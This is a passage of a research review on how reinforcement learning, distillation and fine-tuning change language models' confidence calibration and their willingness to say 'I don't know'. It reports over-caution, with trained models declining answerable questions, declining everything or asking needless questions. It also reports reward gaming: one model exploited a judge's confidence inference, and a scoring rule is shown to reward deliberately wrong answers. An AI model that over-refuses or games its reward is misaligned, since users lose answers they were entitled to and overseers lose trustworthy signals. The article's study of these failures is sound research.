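According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but in these averages only DPO lowered the AUROC, and both methods slightly improved the ECE. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests whether more of it does further harm. It mostly didn't, but it also didn't correct the existing overconfidence.

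The comparison also favours supervised fine-tuning. Its training data included labelled right and wrong solutions, so the model was trained to judge answers as well as give them. Fu and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on correct answers alone, found that confidence usually became less informative. DPO was also at a disadvantage because the rejected answer for every mathematics and trivia question was an empty string. Those pairs trained the model to prefer some answer to none, rather than a right answer to a wrong one.

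The GRPO model was also trained to judge its answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct "yes" or "no". Xie and colleagues sorted each model's TriviaQA answers by confidence into ten equal groups. The middle four groups show what the models learned.

| Group | No further training: accuracy, confidence | GRPO: accuracy, confidence | Supervised: accuracy, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 34%, 0.977 | 30%, 0.000 | 23%, 0.312 |
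| 5th | 45%, 1.000 | 44%, 0.011 | 44%, 0.457 |
| 6th | 59%, 1.000 | 67%, 0.959 | 64%, 0.644 |
| 7th | 74%, 1.000 | 79%, 1.000 | 81%, 0.784 |

GRPO did make the model more cautious here, and selectively so. Its confidence collapsed for answers that were more likely wrong than right and stayed high for the rest. But it could no longer express anything in between. The reward explains this. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model says "yes" with probability *q*, its expected reward is

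$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)=(1-p)+q(2p-1)$$

This is linear in *q*, so the best *q* is 1 when *p* is above one half and 0 when *p* is below it. The best *q* is therefore 0 for an answer with a 44% chance of being right, the same as for an answer with no chance.

Confidence scores are hard to use when nearly all of them are very high or very low. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a chosen threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a search only from 25% to 31%. With the supervised model, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could choose how often the system searched.

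### Penalties without rewards

GRPO rewards right attempts and penalises wrong ones at the same time. To separate the two effects, Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only right attempts in some runs and only wrong ones in others (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

To choose each token, a model scores every candidate and turns the scores into probabilities. Let $\pi_y$ be the probability of token *y*, and $\pi_v$ the probability of any other token *v*. When training rewards *y*, its score rises in proportion to $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$, and the score of each *v* falls in proportion to $\pi_v\pi_y$. A penalty reverses both changes.

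Suppose a model gives the Stone Roses a probability of 0.50, Oasis (the right answer) 0.30 and a third band 0.20, with each name treated as one token. With a step size of 1, penalising "the Stone Roses" changes the probabilities to 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. The other wrong answer gains probability along with Oasis, and the model becomes less sure which band it was. Rewarding "Oasis" instead changes the probabilities to 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19, and each further reward moves Oasis closer to 1. Under penalties alone, a right answer causes no update, so training changes the model less as mistakes become rare.

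The experiments fit this account. Zhu and colleagues tracked entropy on held-out problems, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy dropped quickly in the model trained only on rewards, but stayed close to its original level throughout in the model trained only on penalties. The model trained with GRPO fell in between.

The researchers also measured how often at least one of *k* attempts at a problem was right. Training on rewards alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first attempts, but with more than eight attempts the trained model did worse than the original because it kept giving the same answers. Training on penalties alone improved on the original at nearly every *k* up to 256. On the second model, Qwen3-4B, penalties alone matched GRPO, with 94.0% of first attempts right on the MATH benchmark compared with GRPO's 93.9%.

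So rewards for right answers seem to make a reasoning model more sure, more than penalties for wrong ones do. The penalties only preserved the existing spread of answers and did not make the models less sure than they were at the start. Zhu and colleagues did not measure calibration. Both models were already good at mathematics, which matters because a penalty moves probability towards whatever the model was already likely to produce.

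### Learning from a teacher that has seen the answer

A single reward for a whole attempt gives no hint about which step went wrong. Self-distillation supplies one by using a second copy of the same model as a teacher. The student copy attempts a problem. The teacher copy receives the problem together with a correct solution, and computes how probable each token of the student's attempt now is. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In a simpler version, the teacher writes out its own solution and the student trains on that text. (Kaplan and colleagues used the same name for something else, a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier self.)

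A teacher model that is given the answer is likely to express little doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it usually got wrong, with varying amounts of help. They counted how often it used ten words that tend to mark doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

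| What the model saw | Right answers | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The problem and a short final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The problem and a solution rewritten with help | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The problem and a full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop in doubt words comes from the shorter responses. Per thousand tokens, they fell from 14 to about 5.

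Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct solutions it had written itself. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written them without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the full solution in view. In the second case, its score on MATH500, an easier set, also fell, from 92.2% to 65.5%. The guided solutions showed the model how to go directly to an answer it had already seen, which it can't do on a new problem.

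The loss of doubt words could be a side effect of shorter reasoning rather than a cause of the lower scores. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO and penalised the ten words in all attempts, including correct ones. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is evidence that expressing doubt improves accuracy, but "wait" and "check" also prompt the model to re-examine its work, so the penalty may have suppressed checking as much as doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reports fine-tuning two other models on their own correct solutions with the doubt removed. Their scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, which are losses of two and four correct answers.

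Self-distillation does not always cause this damage. In chemistry it improved accuracy while shortening the responses, apparently because the dataset contains only six types of question, which also appear in the test. In mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems, the model needed space in its responses to revise its reasoning.

Ordinary GRPO sometimes makes a model use more doubt words instead. When Kim and colleagues used it on Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode, the model's responses quickly became longer and contained more of these words. Ma and colleagues trained the same model in the same mode, on different problems, and found that its token probability rose towards 1. Together, these results suggest that a model can learn to express more doubt while it reasons and still become more sure of its final answer.

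### Borrowed certainty

If the student also states its confidence, self-distillation trains that confidence too. A teacher with "Oasis" in its prompt has good reason to be nearly certain of it, but the student has to answer without that information. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that the student therefore learns confidence that only the teacher's information could justify. They tested two versions of self-distillation on two models, using science questions and tool-use tasks.

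Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, one version raised it from 0.971 to 0.996. Zhang and colleagues describe this as worsening overconfidence, but in their table accuracy rose at least as much. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in every comparison, from 58.7 to 48.1 points in one and from 32.4 to 32.0 in another. The clearer harm, in some settings, was that confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In that tool-use test, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, because nearly all the answers had the same confidence.

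Their remedy keeps the teacher's reasoning but replaces its confidence. The student attempts each problem several times and learns to state the share it gets right as its confidence. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use, once with ordinary self-distillation and once with the corrected confidence, then tested both versions on chemistry, which neither had trained on. The ECE was 0.599 with ordinary self-distillation and 0.358 with the corrected confidence. The untrained model's ECE on their science questions was already 0.587, so ordinary self-distillation seems to have left its overconfidence on new subjects roughly unchanged, although they call the 0.599 a collapse. The corrected version reduced the overconfidence.

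### Errors inserted on purpose

A teacher's clean solution contains no mistakes to recover from, so Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) added some in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they inserted a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before each of one to four correct steps. They kept the wrong steps in the text but did not train the models to produce them, so that the models would learn to notice errors without learning to make them.

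Accuracy rose by less than five points in multiplication. In Sudoku it rose by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third. The models had learned to spot inserted errors but often missed natural ones, the kind they made themselves. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors and 8% of natural ones. In multiplication it recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct an error, it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

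The inserted errors were realistic. In multiplication, the program that produced them could exactly reproduce over 95% of the models' natural errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context makes the difference. A model makes its own errors at points where it gives the wrong step the highest probability, and random errors usually fall elsewhere. Training on graded answers has a similar problem, because it tends to miss wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence. The difference in context also helps explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, is better at teaching self-correction. The tasks were narrow and the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might learn more from the same data.

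### Rewarding accurate confidence

If a right-or-wrong reward ignores confidence, a developer can add a term that doesn't. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 after its answer. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right about the Boardwalk. If it states a confidence of 0.40, its reward is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 when it is right and −0.16 when it is wrong, which averages 0.4 × 0.64 − 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.16. If it states 0.95, its reward is 0.9975 when it is right and −0.9025 when it is wrong, which averages about −0.14. Under the ordinary reward, the average would be 0.40 in either case.

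In general, with a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The best confidence to state is therefore *p*, which earns $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with *p*, the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence earns only 0.

Damani and colleagues prove that this works for bounded scoring rules of this kind, and note that the logarithmic score can fail. With a logarithmic penalty, the same answer, with a 40% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.40, would score about −0.27 on average. A wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

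In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy with an ECE of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for the ordinary reward. On the six other datasets, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the untrained model. Its AUROC there was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary reward, so the model had learned to some extent to be less confident when it was wrong, even on new kinds of question. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the model analyzes its uncertainty in writing before it states a number, and that its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy improves during training.

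### What calibrated rewards cost

Later studies have found a larger loss of accuracy. The newest comparison, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), repeated the training with three random seeds.

| Study and test | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
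| Ma and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 0.515 | 0.224 |
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics sets | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Zhang and colleagues, science | 74.5% | 65.8% | 0.169 | 0.143 |
| Zhang and colleagues, tool use | 65.7% | 61.9% | 0.304 | 0.175 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.199 | 0.159 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | 0.182 | 0.075 |

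The loss ranges from about one point to nearly nine. This is consistent with the proof that accuracy and honesty have the same optimum, because the proof describes where training should end, not how it gets there. Ma and colleagues show that for an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy tends to worsen calibration, and vice versa. The formula may also contribute to the loss, because at a stated confidence *c*, a right answer earns only 2*c* more than a wrong one. On hard problems, where honest confidence is low, the model gets little extra reward for finding the answer, and differences in the confidence it happens to state can affect the reward more.

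Several later methods therefore separate the goals of accuracy and calibration. Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning tokens for a correct answer, as usual, and reward the confidence tokens for how close the stated confidence is to a mixture of that attempt's result and the whole group's success rate. Their method reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128 on five mathematics sets. In mathematics runs by Fan and colleagues, it was also more accurate than the ordinary reward, at 72.2%, but its ECE was slightly worse (0.217 against 0.199), so the gain in calibration may depend on the details of training.

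Fan and colleagues blame part of the problem on having models write confidence as a number. Whatever the reward, their models used only a handful of different values, and gave the same ones to right and wrong answers. Their own method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and reads the model's confidence from their relative probability:

$$c=\frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)}$$

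This value varies smoothly, so training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to sample a better number. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts whose results differ most from the model's confidence, such as confident errors. It was the most accurate of the methods tested in both mathematics and code. On mathematics, its AURC was 2.6%, compared with 5.9% for RLCR and 7.9% for the ordinary reward. For models trained on code and tested on mathematics, ECE was 0.117 with CREDO, 0.170 with RLCR and 0.335 with the ordinary reward. However, the confidence never appears in the answer, so a chatbot user would see it only if the developer displayed it.

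Another option is to train the model to give several answers, each with its own confidence. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three. For a patient with fever who is coughing blood, one response gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable, the model found more of them than a single-answer model trained with ordinary RLCR found in three separate attempts. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, the multi-answer model again found more correct answers, and its first answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the single-answer model.

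## How far trained caution carries to new subjects

Developers who train a model to say "I don't know" mainly want it to decline new questions that it would get wrong, not just the training questions. The best-known method is R-Tuning, from 2023, which fine-tunes a model on the right answer wherever it was right and on "I don't know" wherever it was wrong. The R-Tuning paper concluded that declining is a general skill that carries over to other tasks. If so, a model corrected on questions about bands should also become more careful about medicine.

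### Other sets of factual questions

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) applied R-Tuning to Llama 3 8B using ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about how things are related. They then tested the model on TriviaQA, Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and SciQ (science exam questions). Their reliability score rises when a model keeps its right answers and declines questions it used to get wrong. The model scored 79.0 on ParaRel but only 49.5, 43.5 and 39.5 on the other three.

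Their scores also give an estimate of how selectively the model declined, assuming the training turned few wrong answers into right ones. If the model declined at random, the last column would match the first column of figures.

| Test questions | Right before training | Declined after training | Share of declined questions the model had got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (used in training) | 49% | about 45% | about 15% |
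| TriviaQA | 68% | about 58% | about 60% |
| Natural Questions | 37% | about 68% | about 31% |
| SciQ | 65% | about 74% | about 62% |

On ParaRel, which covered the training subject, the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. On the other sets, it still declined questions but was little better than chance at choosing which ones. On TriviaQA, the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 26.3%.

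The narrow training set may partly explain this. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, applied R-Tuning to the same model using TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge. Reliability was 74.4 on TriviaQA, 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on SciQ. Training on varied questions seems to help caution carry over to new subjects, though the comparison is rough because the two studies graded answers differently.

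Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B with rewards instead of labels. They gave it TriviaQA questions along with a confidence threshold $\tau$. The rewards were a rescaled version of the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above $\tau$. They tested the model at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training. They also trained a second copy of the model as a selector, which determines whether to show the original model's answer.

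| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | Natural Questions: answered | Natural Questions: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best of four reward-trained versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Some selectivity carried over to Natural Questions, where the share of answers that were right roughly doubled after reward training, from 26% to 52%. But the thresholds required at least 65%, so the model would have done better under the study's own scoring by declining every question. It also gave only about a third as many right answers as before. The selector had the same problem, although its scores ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than the original model's did, even on the new questions (AUROC 0.787 against 0.648).

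The automatic grader makes these results look somewhat worse than they are, because it accepts only exact matches. A reviewer checked 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong. With those corrections, the selector came close to breaking even on Natural Questions. The differences between the four reward-trained versions changed direction from one training run to the next, so they are little help in deciding which training scheme is best.

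### Other kinds of task

In the tests so far, the model had to recall a short fact from memory. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models on TimeQA, which pairs a passage with a question about a particular time. Some of the questions have no answer, such as whom the actress Anna Karina was married to from 1966 to 1967. She had no husband then, but GPT-4o named one. The training labels marked questions that had no answer, not questions the model had got wrong, so this is a related but different kind of caution.

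The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable questions from MMLU, SQuAD and HellaSwag. SQuAD's questions, like TimeQA's, are about a supplied passage, and HellaSwag's call for the most plausible continuation of a short description.

| Model and training | Correctly declined, SQuAD | Correctly declined, MMLU | Correctly declined, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 13% | 7% | 3% |
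| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, none | 83% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 69% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewards | 1% | 3% | 2% |

The larger model improved most on SQuAD, where the format was familiar. On the other two sets, it still answered more than four-fifths of the questions it should have declined. It also wrongly declined more of the answerable questions (134 instead of 44 on HellaSwag). Zhou and colleagues write that supervised training on the easier half of TimeQA consistently improved both models, but the smaller one got worse on SQuAD. After reward training, it almost stopped declining. They conclude that the ability to abstain is hard to transfer to new domains.

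An and colleagues got a better result when they changed the task in another way. They took the Llama model that had learned to decline trivia questions when answering from memory and gave it questions together with documents containing the answers. Its wrong answers fell from 28.8% to 11.8%, while its right answers fell from 71.2% to 61.0%. The model lost 0.6 right answers for each wrong one it avoided, compared with about 2.5 if it had declined at random. So some selective caution carried over from recalling facts to reading them.

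R-Tuning may have worked better because of how its labels were chosen. They depend on the model's own errors, so the model can learn to respond to its own uncertainty, which is also present when it reads. TimeQA labels depend on a property of the passage, and HellaSwag has no such passage to check. But no experiment has compared the two kinds of label directly, and the studies used different models and tests.

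The R-Tuned Llama also declined 98% of questions that nobody can answer and 92% of questions with false premises. Those test sets contain only questions that a model should decline, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

Even a small change in the prompt can stop a model from declining questions as it was trained to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left this instruction out of every test prompt, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend that developers include it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

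In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, the trained models also declined 20–30% of requests for long factual answers on one hard benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution learned from short questions. But the same training rewarded long answers only if every claim was supported, and a model can avoid unsupported claims by declining to answer. The long-answer training may therefore have directly taught the models to decline.

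### Why models learn to decline quickly, and too often

In the same study, a model earned 1 point for answering a short question correctly, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for answering wrongly. The share of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply within the first 40 training steps, while accuracy barely changed. Accuracy rose clearly only after the share of wrong answers had levelled off. Over the whole run, one version of the training cut MiMo-7B's wrong answers from 61.5% to 26.9% and raised its right answers from 36.5% to 43.3%.

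The way GRPO scores each attempt against its group helps explain the speed. Suppose that one of eight attempts at a question is "I don't know" and the other seven are wrong. The average reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the abstention scores

$$A=\frac{0.1-0.0125}{0.033}\approx 2.65$$

One right answer among seven wrong ones would also score 2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. A reward of 0.1 can therefore change the model as much as a reward of 1. "Oasis" is the right answer to very few questions, but the model can answer "I don't know" to any question, so each hard question reinforces that response.

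This also makes it easy to train in too much caution. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, giving it 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. The model would have scored best by answering only when its chance of being right was above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, but it followed this rule only loosely. Below a critical penalty, it still answered most of the problems it should have declined. At 1.25 times that penalty, it declined 11% of the held-out problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the rest. At four times the critical penalty, it declined even problems it had always solved.

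The mix of training questions can have an equally abrupt effect. When 12.4% of the TimeQA questions were unanswerable, reward training produced a model that seldom declined. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, the model declined everything. Their rewards make both outcomes likely. Declining an unanswerable question earned 1 point, and a right answer to an answerable question earned up to 2. Let *u* be the share of unanswerable questions and *r* the average reward for answering an answerable one. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart does better by always answering if

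$$(1-u)\,r>u$$

*r* only has to be above 0.14 when *u* is 0.124, but it has to be above 1 when *u* is 0.5, which is hard for a small model. The result is the kind of blind guess that Kang and colleagues described for unfamiliar questions.

Supervised training involves a similar but less abrupt trade-off. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share labelled "I don't know". A larger share reduced wrong answers, but every mix that did so also made the model decline questions it could have answered correctly.

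Noisy labels account for part of the problem. R-Tuning labels a question as known when the model guesses the answer by luck, and as unknown when the model slips on something it knows. An and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the model's internal state whether the model would answer correctly. For questions near the probe's dividing line, its AUROC was below 0.6, barely better than chance. When they fine-tuned Llama only on the quarter of questions farthest from that line, reliability rose from 74.4 to 77.1 on the familiar TriviaQA questions and from 58.7 to 64.0 on the new ones from Natural Questions. The clearer examples therefore helped more on the new questions.

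### What abstention training does to recent corrections

Developers often correct a model's answers first and teach it to decline later. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether the later training undoes the earlier corrections in a 3-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Fine-tuning on right answers corrected 57 errors in the test set and introduced 29 new ones. It also made the model slightly less likely to decline. When none of the options fitted, the model correctly chose "none of the above" 54.6% of the time, down from 56.4% before fine-tuning.

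Zhang then tried several ways of getting this corrected model to decline. Some trained it further, while others left it unchanged and used a probe of its output scores to decide when to replace its answer with "none of the above".

| Method | Newly corrected answers lost (of 57) | Other right answers lost (of about 4,850) | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abstention training | 34 (60%) | 106 (2.2%) | 87.5% |
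| Training with an added image–text signal | 17 (30%) | 45 (0.9%) | 64.7% |
| Unchanged model, probe at its default threshold | 12 (21%) | 286 (5.9%) | 92.2% |
| Unchanged model, probe with a stricter threshold | 2 (4%) | 6 (0.1%) | 74.1% |

Abstention training made the model lose its new corrections at more than 25 times the rate of its other right answers. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have seen how many corrections the model had lost.

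The probe also removed the new corrections at a higher rate than other right answers, and forgetting can't explain this because the probe didn't alter the model. The model was probably less confident in the new corrections, which made its output look more like its output on questions with no right option. A classifier that used a separate image–text model, and so had no access to the answering model's output, did not consistently remove the new corrections at a higher rate. One version removed 47% of them and 44% of the other right answers, and another removed 11% and 24%.

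Zhang did not compare the new corrections with older answers in which the model had equally low confidence, so it is unclear whether recency itself matters. The evidence is also thin, because the 57 corrections come from only 28 groups of images and Zhang trained the model only once. On a separate set of science diagrams, the model lost only 4 of 836 right answers after ordinary abstention training, but those 4 included 2 of its 8 new corrections.

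The stricter threshold in the last row limits this damage. Zhang used separate questions to set it so that the probe would remove right answers on no more than 0.5% of answerable questions. With this threshold, however, the model correctly declined less often than after ordinary training.

### Abstention training in a production model

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company trained a 501-billion-parameter model to decline questions. Reflection generated short factual questions from web documents in the pretraining data, such as what year the photographer Herman Leonard opened his studio in Greenwich Village. It filtered out questions that were ambiguous, depended on the current date or rested on a false premise.

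Beam rarely declined to answer at first, so rewards had few abstentions to reinforce. Reflection therefore began with supervised examples, two-thirds of them abstentions and one-third right answers. The examples came from an earlier version of Beam that had already learned to decline, which answered each question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. Reflection took abstentions from questions where this version mostly declined and was otherwise wrong, and right answers from questions where it was mostly right and otherwise declined. As in R-Tuning, the labels depended on which questions Beam itself could answer, but Reflection left out questions where its answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

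For the reward stage, Reflection sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions where all 16 earned the same reward. It sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. In the low bands, it kept only questions that the model had declined at least once. The model could then learn something from every question, and neither easy nor hard questions dominated.

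A right answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0, so answering had a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right was above one half. Reflection first tried a five-level reward that also distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, but the model learned to exploit the way the judge inferred confidence from wording. The final version counted a hedged answer as declining.

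During training, confident errors on held-out questions became less common, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed roughly stable. The model therefore became selectively cautious, at least on new questions of the same type. Reflection notes that the training leads to fewer wrong answers rather than more right ones.

After the reward stage, the model's caution also held up better when it reasoned for longer. Before that stage, the model gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions it declined at low effort. Afterwards, it did so for only 12%.

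In another part of Beam's training, a cautious habit spread too far. Reflection trained the model on tasks that sometimes required it to ask the user for missing information. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to add penalties to stop it.

### What scores for finished models can show

Reflection also compares Beam with other open-weight models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose index accounts for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Reflection reports only this index for the finished models, although it warns that a single index can hide the difference between a model that guesses and one that declines to answer too often. For example, if an index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a model with 40% right and 30% wrong scores the same as one with 25% right and 15% wrong.

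| Model | AA-Omniscience index | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 22.6 | 44.5% |
| Inkling | 14.2 | 43.9% |
| Beam | 10.8 | 41.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 8.6 | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.6 | 44.5% |

GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have the same score on SimpleQA Verified, another set of short factual questions, but their AA-Omniscience indexes differ by 16 points. On AA-Omniscience, GLM may decline more of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, or it may answer more questions correctly. Separate rates of right, wrong and declined answers would help settle this.

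Comparing finished models does not show what made one more cautious than another, because they differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training. The prompt and the reasoning effort also affect how often they decline. Comparing one model before and after abstention training, as Reflection did during Beam's training, is more informative. But factual questions made up only about 3% of the tasks in that reward stage, and the other tasks could have changed the model's caution too. The released Beam also combines this model with a second one trained for coding and other long tasks, so its caution may differ from what Reflection measured during training. To isolate the effect of the factual questions, a developer would have to repeat the training without them and compare the two models on subjects that neither had practised.
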